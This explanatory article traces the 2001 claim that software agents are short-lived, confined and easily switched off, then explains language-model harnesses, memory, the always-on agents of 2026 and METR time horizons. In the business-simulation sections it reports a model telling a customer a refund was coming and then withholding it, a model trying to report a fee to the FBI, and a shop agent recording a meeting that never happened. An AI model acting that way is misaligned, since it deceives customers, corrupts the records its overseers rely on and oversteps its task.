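# Why software agents are short-lived, confined and easily stopped, and what that keeps them from doing

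## Software agents and the 2001 account of their limits

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone by choosing its own actions in an environment it did not create, such as a file system, an email account, a company network or the open web. Research on agents goes back to the late 1970s. Companies adopted them enthusiastically in the mid-1990s and again in the 2020s, once large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive) could work out a course of action from a request in plain English. In July 2001, Jeffrey Bradshaw and seven co-authors argued in print that agents were doing so little because of the surroundings in which they ran. They wrote that an agent could not easily maintain relationships with other agents or travel freely, and could be shut down by anyone who found the power switch.

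### Agents and ordinary programs

All software agents are programs, but it is hard to say which programs count as agents. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposed that an agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of an agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not meet this definition because its output does not normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone runs it again.

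A spell checker that a writer starts from a menu to list the errors in a finished document is an ordinary program, for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that does the same task while the writer types, correcting words on the fly, may well be an agent, because it keeps running and each correction changes the text it reads next.

This is a low bar, and Franklin and Graesser admitted that a thermostat clears it. A stricter definition comes from the computer scientist Ian Foster. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as a tuple (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*):

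- *G* is a goal, possibly incomplete and possibly changing.
- Π is a generator that works out courses of action while the agent is running.
- *M* is memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour.
- *E* is the interface to the environment, meaning the actions available and the observations that come back.

Foster offers this as an analysis of the concept and leaves a formal model for later. The analysis depends mostly on Π. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of servers in a desired configuration, runs continuously and acts without prompting, yet Foster excludes it because its developers fixed in advance which correction follows which deviation. A spell checker with a fixed list of corrections would presumably be excluded too. Foster treats the matter as a continuum, from fixed procedures through planners to systems that work out their course of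 action as they go. Most software sold as agents in the 1990s was far from that last kind.

### What the 1990s expected

Hyacinth Nwana, a researcher at the telecommunications company BT, surveyed the field in *Software Agents* (1996). Nwana saw no chance of a consensus definition and instead listed what agents should have: autonomy (working without human guidance), cooperation with other agents, and the ability to learn. Nwana also sorted agents by mobility, separating those that stay on one machine from those that move around a network.

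A demonstrator at Carnegie Mellon University used cooperating agents to arrange a visitor's day on campus. Some agents looked up the visitor's interests and employer online and resolved any inconsistencies they found. A hosting agent then chose faculty members who might want a meeting, asked their calendar agents when they were free, and booked the rooms, checking with a human organiser along the way. Nwana thought the system pretty smart, but warned that most of the systems in the survey were demonstrators and that turning them into usable products would be harder.

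Market forecasts went well beyond that. Ovum, a British market research firm, predicted that sales of agent software and products in the United States and Europe would grow from an estimated $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion in 2000. Nwana called such predictions perhaps overly optimistic and quoted two MIT researchers who criticized the agents already on sale. Pattie Maes wrote that commercially available agents barely justified the name. Lenny Foner wrote that many of them failed badly when something went wrong, and so did not inspire enough trust for people to give them more than trivial tasks. Both complaints concern the quality of the agents themselves, which matters for judging what Bradshaw's group wrote five years later.

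### The argument of 2001

Bradshaw worked at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Pensacola, Florida. "Terraforming" is a science-fiction word for giving a barren planet an atmosphere so that people can live on it, and Bradshaw, Suri and colleagues (2001), in *Terraforming cyberspace*, an article in the magazine *Computer*, compared the networks of the day to Mars before any such treatment. In a workshop paper of the same year with the same main title, Bradshaw, Suri and colleagues made the complaint in its most vivid form. Neither text sets it out as a formal argument, but it has the makings of one:

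- **Premise: weak peer relationships.** Promoters describe agents as collaborative, but agents do not easily sustain long, rich dealings with one another, let alone take part in a community.
- **Premise: restricted movement.** Some agents can in principle move themselves from machine to machine, but practical restrictions on when and where they can go hold them back.
- **Premise: easy termination.** An agent is supposedly autonomous, yet its existence is at the mercy of "the first passerby who happens to find the power switch".
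- **Intermediate conclusion.** Designers therefore build most agents for "short insignificant lives and a small and relatively static world".
- **Final conclusion.** People therefore rarely use agents for critical, long-lived, secure or high-risk tasks, for tasks that need agents to migrate widely, or for collaborations among large numbers of agents.

All of this rests on the authors' experience. They reported no survey of agents in use, no figures for how long agents ran and no count of the tasks that organisations gave them. The abstract of Bradshaw's 1999 talk, *Steps Toward the Permanent Colonization of Cyberspace*, had already given all three premises in nearly the same words. Experienced builders of agent systems are worth listening to on what their systems could not do, but "rarely" is a claim about frequency, which nobody had measured.

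The workshop paper also contains some evidence against its final conclusion. It describes the CoABS Grid, a system funded by the US defence research agency DARPA for connecting agents and older software built by different teams. The US Navy had used the Grid in a series of fleet exercises, and parts of the Army and Air Force were using it too. In early tests, its builders registered up to 10,000 agents without any loss of performance. These were large exceptions, and the authors knew them at first hand. The conclusion still holds, because the Navy's use was in exercises rather than war, and registering 10,000 agents in a directory doesn't show that they can work together.

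It was also less certain that agents could be stopped easily. Five years earlier, Franklin and Graesser had written that a human can pull the plug on an agent, "but not always", because a user might be unable to recall a mobile agent loose on the internet. The worry faded as mobile agents failed to spread, but it shows that the premise of easy termination describes agents confined to known machines. The premise does not fit computer viruses well, though Franklin and Graesser also counted them as a kind of agent.

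The inferences are weaker than the premises. Bradshaw and colleagues assumed that hostile surroundings keep agents short-lived and narrow, but an agent may instead lack protection because its task is short. A designer who wants an agent to sort one afternoon's email, for example, has no reason to protect it from a power cut or equip it for long-term dealings with other agents.

A more serious alternative to the view that agents' design limited their use is that people may have kept agents away from important work because the agents were not good enough at it, as the remarks of Maes and Foner suggest. Foster, looking back from 2026, takes a similar view. Foster argues that for two decades grid systems had robust machinery for sharing resources but followed predefined rules, while agent systems could reason flexibly only within narrow domains, and that language models then supplied what was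 missing. Bradshaw and colleagues had instead argued that building smarter and stronger agents would not be enough, and that researchers had to transform the environment with rules and services that the platform itself would provide.

If the surroundings were the main obstacle, much smarter agents in the same surroundings should have stayed marginal. If competence was the obstacle, use should have grown as soon as the models improved, even in the same surroundings. The agents of 2026 come close to testing these two diagnoses, but the test is messy because the agents' builders improved the models and rebuilt the surroundings at the same time.

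### How a language-model agent works

In late 2026 the word "agent" usually refers to a language-model agent, a system that repeatedly calls a large language model to choose each next action. The model alone receives text, returns text and keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Foster does not count it as an agent. When Anthropic opened its Claude models to developers in 2023, it sold little more than access to the bare model. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the arrangement as one request and one model turn, after which the customer's own application decided what happened next.

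The harness is ordinary software that turns the model into an agent. It runs the loop and offers the model tools, which are operations such as running a command or searching the web. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, followed one small job through the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). In his example, a programmer asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

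The harness puts that sentence at the end of a longer list and sends the whole list to the model. The list opens with general instructions and descriptions of the tools. A note then describes the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, and explains when to ask the programmer for permission. The list also names the working folder. The model outputs some reasoning and a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The model cannot execute anything, so the harness runs the command, adds the reasoning, the call and the text of the file to the end of the list, and sends the entire list again.

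Each further round works the same way on a longer list. The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool call, only a message telling the programmer that the diagram is in place. Control then returns to the programmer. A run is everything from the request to that final message. If the programmer objects that the diagram is missing the bike shed (Bolin's example), the harness adds the objection to the list and a second run begins in the same session. The session is the whole transcript of messages and tool calls.

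Resending everything sounds wasteful, and Bolin concedes that the amount of data sent grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose the opening list has *b* tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and each round adds *k* more. Call number *i* then carries *b* + (*i* − 1)*k* tokens, and *n* calls together carry

*nb* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2.

If the opening list has 10,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, a hundred calls send almost six million tokens to produce a transcript of about 110,000. OpenAI could avoid much of this repetition by keeping the conversation on its servers. Codex does not use that option, mainly so that each request is complete in itself and customers who want none of their data stored can use Codex. The model's own computation takes the most resources, but OpenAI keeps it roughly proportional to the length of the conversation by reusing work already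 done on the unchanged beginning of the list.

A harder constraint is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can use in one call. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single run and fill the window, so Codex replaces the list given to the model with a shorter substitute once it passes a set size. Only that list makes the hundredth call a continuation of the first, because the model would have the same general ability with any other list.

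### Three things called "the agent"

Codex in this form runs its harness on the programmer's own computer. Services that host agents for customers have to decide where to put each part. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an early design in which the session, the harness and the sandbox shared a single container, an isolated software environment that starts and stops as a unit. If the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then separated the parts. They moved the session into a log outside the container, and the harness can only add to this log. The sandbox became another tool, which the harness starts when needed.

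According to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026), an option that opened in November 2026 lets customers run the harness, the sandboxes and the database of sessions on their own premises, while Claude still runs on another organisation's machines and receives each prompt over the network.

So "the agent" may mean the model, the running process or the stored record, and each can end without the others.

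An agent stops using a model when the model's developer withdraws it or the customer switches to another, but the harness and the record remain. Anthropic advises customers to switch in this way when a new model comes out, and to rerun their tests afterwards. Rerunning the tests is sensible because a new model can behave differently with the same harness. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets became unnecessary.

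The process ends when it crashes, when its host restarts or when someone kills it. In the separated design, very little is lost, because a new copy of the harness can fetch the log and resume from the last recorded event. In the single-container design, the same failure or shutdown could have destroyed the log too.

The record lasts until someone deletes it. After that, the model and the harness work as well as before, but they have nothing to resume. In Anthropic's product, "agent" can also mean a configuration consisting of a choice of model, a prompt, a set of tools and the guardrails around them. The configuration is also a stored record, but it describes how the agent should work and doesn't record what it has done. A customer can run many sessions from one configuration.

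These distinctions mattered less in practice in 2001. The agents that Bradshaw's group had in mind were mostly Java programs. A running Java program kept its variables and its place in the code in one host's memory, and standard Java could not save all of that on demand. Cutting the power therefore ended nearly everything that anyone could have meant by "the agent". In 2026, cutting the power still stops a process abruptly, but whether it ends the agent depends on where the record is and whether anything will start a new process to read it. Foster adds that if someone copies an agent's memory and runs both copies, it is unclear which is the original, or which should answer for commitments made before the split.

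Some current products do not fit the phrase "short insignificant lives" well. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. One consumer version is Claude Duet, a personal assistant that Anthropic released as a limited preview in October 2026. It has its own virtual machine. Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* explains that it checks its user's connected accounts every few hours, because constant checking would use up the subscription's limits much faster. Its indefinite life seems to be a long series of short runs with a lasting record between them. Help Net Security reports that agents inside companies already work unattended on fixing broken software builds and sorting security alerts.

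Better models may not have refuted the 2001 diagnosis. Anthropic staff who help customers deploy agents write that "infrastructure is what separates a prototype from a production agent". Anthropic sells such infrastructure, but Bradshaw and colleagues made a similar argument about a very different generation of software. It is still unclear which of the three premises hold for agents built with this infrastructure, and whether the rarity of agents in important work ever followed from those premises.

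## How long an agent lasts and what it remembers

Bradshaw's group blamed the short lives of agents on their surroundings. A language-model agent is short-lived for a more immediate reason, which is that the model keeps nothing between calls. Anything the agent is to know about its past has to fit into the context window of the next call. A developer who wants an agent to last has to decide what to save, where to store it and when to return it to the model.

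### How a run comes to an end

In Codex, a run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The agent loop in Hanov's *Building Autonomous AI Agents* can end the same way, but it also stops after a fixed number of rounds, even if the agent has not finished, because a model can keep calling tools without getting closer to its goal.

The context window sets another limit, and it is easy to work out where it falls. Suppose the window holds *W* tokens, the harness reserves *r* of them for the reply, the opening list takes *b*, and each round adds *k*. The last call that fits is number

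1 + (*W* − *r* − *b*)/*k*, rounded down.

If an agent's opening list takes 10,000 tokens, each round adds 1,000 and the agent keeps 20,000 in reserve, a 200,000-token window has room for 171 calls and a million-token window has room for 971. A busy agent can still fill the larger window in a day.

The Typical Set's *your agent framework is a chatbot* describes the usual coding agents as having a single session, held in memory and cleared when the programmer exits. That is a little overstated, since Claude Code and Codex can both reopen a saved transcript, though a person usually has to start this.

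A single run can last many hours. In September 2025 a customer of Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code on its own for 30 hours, according to iTnews' *Anthropic launches Claude 4.5, touts better abilities, targets business customers*. An earlier run by a different customer, using Claude Opus 4, lasted seven hours. Both figures come from Anthropic's chief product officer and the jobs were different, so they are anecdotes about what is possible.

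Waiting causes more trouble for an agent than working does. *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, a Google tutorial (Saboo and Dong, 2026), describes an agent that helps a company onboard a new employee. The agent sends a welcome packet, waits days for signatures, arranges accounts, waits for a laptop to arrive, and sends a schedule for the first day. The job takes two weeks, and the agent spends most of that time waiting.

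A developer could save the full conversation and resend it after each wait. Saboo and Dong describe three problems with this. Old tool outputs and repeated instructions pile up until the model loses track of which step it is on. The company pays to reprocess thousands of irrelevant messages at every call. When the agent resumes after three idle days, the model often invents steps that never happened, such as an approval that nobody gave. They give no failure rates, but researchers have measured part of the problem.

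### Accuracy falls before the window is full

Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, hid one relevant sentence in a long text and then asked about it in different words. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semperoper, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with the city, because it cannot answer by matching words. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly when the text was short and 69.7% when it ran to 32,000 tokens, a quarter of what its window could hold.

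*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models and found that longer inputs made them less reliable, even on simple tasks. In a comparison that applies directly to agents, the models answered questions about a user's past chats better when given only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens, than when given the whole history, about 113,000 tokens. The researchers worked for Chroma, which sells a database for finding relevant passages, so the result suited their employer, but it agrees with *NoLiMa*.

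Results like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI's MRCR test places several nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76% on the version with eight such requests in a million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, only a few months older, had scored 18.5%. Models have improved further since then, but finding a passage is the easier part of using a long record. Even a model that could find anything in a million tokens would eventually run out of room.

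### Four ways to carry the past forward

When a harness shortens an overlong list of messages, it usually replaces the older ones with a summary written by a model. Developers call this compaction. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a program that does it in stages. Before each request, the program subtracts the space reserved for the reply from the size of the context window. If the conversation exceeds what remains, the program compresses some of it, then summarises more drastically, then moves material into files, checking the size after each stage. If the request still does not fit, the program returns an error instead of sending it.

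Whoever writes a summary has to guess what will matter later. In the onboarding example, "the employee signed the documents" is an adequate summary until someone finds that the employee signed an old version of the contract. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge that summarising can lose information, but they have not measured how much. The loss is permanent unless the harness keeps the original. Anthropic's hosted agents keep it in the session log outside the container, and the harness can fetch any part of that log, including the events just before a particular moment. Even then, the agent won't look for a missing detail unless something prompts it to.

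**Notes in files.** An agent can write its plans, decisions and unfinished work in a file and read it at the start of the next run. The notes survive compaction word for word, and a person can open the file and correct it. But they contain only what the model selected, and a mistake in them can mislead every later run. Zhang and Jiang also point out that a file on one machine is no use to an agent whose tools have since moved to another.

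Saboo and Dong recommend a stricter kind of note. Their program stores the agent's progress explicitly, apart from the chat history, so the model does not have to infer from hundreds of old messages whether the documents have come back. This deals well with the invented approvals, at least for steps that the developer foresaw, but a developer cannot make a field for everything a new employee might say.

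**Searchable memory.** The harness can instead store many small items and retrieve a few when they seem relevant. Typically it converts each item and the current question into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the items whose numbers are closest to the question's. The store can grow far beyond the context window, but the agent can't use an item that the search misses. An outdated item can also match a question just as well as its replacement. If the new employee's start date moved from the 3rd to the 10th, a search for the start date could match both dates.

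*LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2025) tested these weaknesses with 500 questions about long chat histories. Some required the model to combine several conversations, notice that a fact had changed, or recognise that the user had never given the answer. Commercial assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30% in accuracy when they had to recall information across many conversations. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) fed text to agents piece by piece, as it would arrive in use, and included facts that later pieces overturned. When a question required several facts and some of them had changed, every method scored in single digits. Both tests used models that have since been superseded, and the second deliberately used difficult material, but an assistant that works for the same person for a year will also have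 to deal with changing facts.

**Retraining.** A developer can also train the model further on the agent's experience, which stores the lesson in the model itself and takes up no room in the context window. This suits general habits better than particular facts, because nobody can inspect a trained model to find what it learned about one customer, or delete just that. New training can also damage what the model learned earlier. In a classic 1989 demonstration, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two, and the second round of training erased most of what it had learned in the first. Later methods reduce the damage, but retraining a large model after every conversation would still be slow and expensive, and today's personal agents depend on stored text.

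### Inside an always-on agent

Anthropic's guide of November 2026 shows how developers combine these remedies into an agent that runs indefinitely. The loop is the same as in any other agent. Around it the guide puts five parts:

- An **event inbox** collects whatever might need the agent's attention.
- **Timers** wake the agent at chosen moments when nothing has happened to wake it.
- **Memory** carries information from one run to the next.
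- **Permissions** determine what the agent may do alone and what needs a person's consent.
- An **outbox** carries the agent's messages and finished work to the user.

The inbox seems the least interesting of the five, but the guide explains why developers should not leave it out. Letting each source, such as an email account or a calendar, start the agent directly would be simpler, but two events that arrived together would start two competing runs, and a crash at the wrong moment could lose an event. In the simplest inbox, a small program called a handler writes each event to a list in a database, and a second program, the worker, takes events from the list and starts the agent.

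Suppose a furniture shop uses such an agent, and on Tuesday afternoon a customer emails to ask where a table has got to.

1. The email service notifies the handler, which adds the event to the list. The model has not run yet. If the service sends the same notice twice, the inbox can recognise the duplicate and drop it.
2. The worker takes the event, marks it as in progress and opens a session.
3. The harness gives the model its instructions, the email and whatever memory seems relevant, perhaps a note that the shop offers a refund after ten days' delay.
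4. The model calls a tool to check the courier's tracking page, finds the table stuck at a depot and drafts a reply.
5. The shop's permissions require the owner's approval for outgoing email. The draft therefore goes to the outbox, which delivers it to the owner's phone. The agent also sets a timer to check the parcel again on Thursday.
6. The harness saves a record that the table is at the depot and that a draft awaits approval. The worker marks the event as done, and the agent goes back to sleep.

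When the owner approves the draft two hours later, the approval is a new event and may start a new session. The model in that session has not processed the customer's email, so it can send the right reply to the right person only if the record from step 6 is good enough.

Anthropic says that "always on" describes what the user experiences, and that the agent "spends most of its time asleep". It uses no tokens while asleep. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who host agents on its network, calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". On Cloudflare's system, stored data and schedules survive while the agent sleeps, but variables in memory and network requests still waiting for an answer are lost, so the developer has to save anything important before the process stops.

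The assistants described in *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) are awake for a few minutes a day; five minutes would be about a third of one per cent of the day. Baeke rejected running a container around the clock for each assistant because it would spend 99% of its time waiting for a message. Starting a fresh container for each request and discarding it afterwards would be cheap, but the assistant would lose its installed tools and half-finished spreadsheets. Baeke instead gave each assistant a small virtual machine that the host suspends and later restores from a snapshot.

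An agent uses few resources while it sleeps, but it may respond late. An email service that sends a notification when a message arrives can wake the agent within seconds. Claude Duet checks its user's accounts every few hours, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* lists missed updates between checks among its limitations. If an agent checks every four hours, a message that arrives at a random moment waits two hours on average and four at worst. That delay is acceptable for an unpaid invoice but can be too long for a change to a meeting that afternoon.

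### The products of late 2026

Four large companies released always-on agents within about six weeks. Meta opened Muse to users in the United States on 8 September 2026. It runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, takes messages through an app or WhatsApp, and asks before sending email or buying anything, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). Later that month Microsoft launched Autopilot, which it called a "proactive and long-running agent built for enterprise", according to Kiplinger.

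OpenAI followed on 29 September with *Introducing dots*, which presents dots as always-on agents "built to handle everything". At first they came only with expensive subscriptions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dated 2 December, announces that they are available on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and says that a dot can take on ongoing responsibilities, such as watching for a suitable apartment. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot keeps making progress between conversations unless the user pauses it, which they can do at any time.

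Anthropic came last, on 21 October. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) says Duet will send a short brief each morning and a message during the day only when something needs the user. Duet can also continue a long task after the user closes the app. According to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), users can open separate channels for different topics, and all the channels share one memory, which starts with what the user's Claude account already holds. Duet therefore looks like a single assistant to the user, however many sessions lie behind it.

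OpenAI's help pages describe what an agent retains in more detail than most. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports, based on those pages at launch, that a dot makes its own memories from the apps its user connects. Disconnecting an app stops the dot from reading anything new from it but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved. At that point, users could not view or edit individual memories. They could only reset the dot, which deletes all its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks. When a dot does research nobody requested, it can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages or control a browser.

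A wrong note is therefore hard to remove without removing everything else, and the user may never learn it exists. It is also too early to know how these products age. In early December 2026, Muse, the oldest of the four, had been public for less than three months. The best evidence on longer periods comes from simulations and a shop.

### Can an agent run a business for a year?

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses, designed its best-known test, *Vending-Bench*, so that no single step is hard. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, with a $2 daily fee. The model had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings over and over, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and had a notepad and a searchable database for anything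 older.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 across five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried, but its worst run ended with less than the original $500. In one failure, it assumed that stock had arrived because the delivery date had come. When it could not find the goods, it decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Every model had runs that failed in similar ways, and most did not recover.

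Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the context window filled and when a run went wrong. Memory may still have contributed, because once the window was full the model depended on its notes for the rest of the run. But the finding suggests that a bigger window alone would not have saved the business. The delivery mistake was a false belief that the model acted on without checking.

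Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. It simulates a full year of running a simple business, with delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to overcharge, and scores the model by its bank balance at the end. At release, Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of $5,478, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $3,839. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. These models could keep the business going for the simulated year, which their predecessors could not do dependably. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so they were still far from running it well.

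Opus 4.6 also told a customer that a refund was on its way, then decided to save money by not paying it. An agent can remember a promise and still break it, so better memory alone would not make an agent a reliable long-term partner.

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend in a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's first report, *Project Vend* (June 2025), covers about a month in which an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them.

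On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. The invented meeting seems to have helped Claudius return to normal, but this was luck, because a false entry in an agent's notes looks the same as a true one when the next run reads it.

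The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, went much better. Anthropic moved Claudius to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and expanded the shop to New York and London. It also gave Claudius a system for keeping track of customers, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, and an instruction to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The shop rarely had a losing week after that. Anthropic thought the procedures had helped a lot. It was less impressed by a second agent, appointed as chief executive, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Because the model and the record-keeping changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Staff could still talk Claudius into bad ideas, so the improvement was mostly in routine business.

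### One agent or many?

Whether any of this amounts to a long life depends on whether a chain of runs is one agent. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* separates three senses of "long-running" that blur together in practice: the ability to complete tasks that would take a person a long time, execution that goes on for hours or days, and persistent agency, an identity that outlives any single task and accumulates memory. The 30-hour coding job involved long execution but did not need persistent agency, while Baeke's assistants have persistent agency but run for only minutes a day.

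The case for counting the chain as one agent begins with the agent's purpose. The furniture shop's customer wants to know whether Thursday's follow-up will happen, and does not care whether the same process makes it. Cloudflare takes this view when it defines the agent by its identity and stored data. We think of people and organisations in a similar way. A person is still the same person after sleeping, and a law firm keeps its obligations when the partner who took them on retires.

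A sleeping person wakes with the same brain, but an agent starts each new session with a model that has learned nothing from earlier sessions, plus some text about them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. Good handover notes can keep such a project going for years, but the work is still done by different engineers. On this view, the user of an always-on agent is dealing with a succession of short-lived agents that share a name and stored notes. The view also explains failures that would be strange in a single continuous worker, such as remembering an approval that nobody gave.

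The first answer is more useful for judging the 2001 diagnosis. Bradshaw's group cared about short lives because they thought short-lived agents could not take on lasting work, but a chain of runs can do lasting work if each run picks up the commitments of the one before. People can test how well this works by asking an agent in its sixth week what it agreed to in its first and seeing whether it acts accordingly. By that measure, some agents in 2026 have long lives, though their continuity is limited by the quality of their records. A user who resets a dot ends such a life without switching off any machine.

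## Why longer tasks fail more often

An agent with perfect notes can still fail at a long job, because one bad mistake can ruin the result and a longer job gives it more chances to make one. This gives designers a reason to keep agents' tasks short, separate from the need to stop or confine them. Researchers have also measured how task length limits agents.

### A constant chance of a fatal error

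Suppose an agent has the same small chance in every minute of a task of making an error it can't recover from. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success. An agent that finishes a one-hour task 90% of the time would finish a two-hour task 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a ten-hour task only 35% of the time.

Let *h* be the length of task that the agent completes half the time. It then completes a task of length 2*h* a quarter of the time and one of length 3*h* an eighth of the time. For a task of any length *t*, the chance of success is

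*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Turning this round gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

For an agent with an *h* of 16 hours, the formula gives these limits:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

So an agent that manages a two-day job half the time is 99% dependable only on jobs of about a quarter of an hour.

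The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this model fitted the test results of that time about as well as a more complicated curve. Ord called *h* the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Radioactive atoms don't become more likely to decay as they age, and on this model an agent ten hours into a task is no more likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

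The model also helps explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from their mistakes. He offered the constant failure rate as a rough regularity, and warned that it might not hold for other kinds of task.

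### What a time horizon measures

Ord's data came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR calls *h* a model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR has applied it since.

METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of its own quality testers. The model being tested then attempts each task six times, inside a harness. METR fits a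 curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, and uses it to find the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

A horizon therefore measures difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 30 hours coding for a customer in 2025, but that was running time, so it can't be compared with a horizon.

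METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The people METR times have also never seen the task before. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says someone who knew the project would probably be quicker.

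### The half-life model does not fit exactly

On the half-life model, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's estimates give lower ratios:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
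| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 4 h | 0.25 |

Ord used the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Mythos Preview, the longer horizon comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and the shorter from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

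The individual ratios are not very reliable. METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so their ratio depends entirely on the curve's steepness, and the 0.09 for Opus 4.5 predates METR's March 2026 correction to its calculations. But all the ratios differ from the prediction in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios between 0.17 and 0.25.

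A low ratio means that success falls away more gradually than the half-life model predicts. The agent fails more often than expected on tasks shorter than *h* and less often on longer ones. Statisticians describe such curves by adding one number, κ (kappa), to the formula:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ).

This is the half-life model again when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. A ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a κ of 0.82, and a ratio of 0.18 to 0.67. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people.

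The difference matters most to anyone who needs reliability. If κ is 0.7, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.2 hours under the half-life model, and a 99% horizon of just over two minutes, compared with 14. On a 64-hour task, though, the agent does better than the half-life model predicts, with a 16% chance of success instead of 6%.

Ord has since accepted that agents probably don't fail at a constant rate, and that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the curves showing this decline can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they settle into a task, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty.

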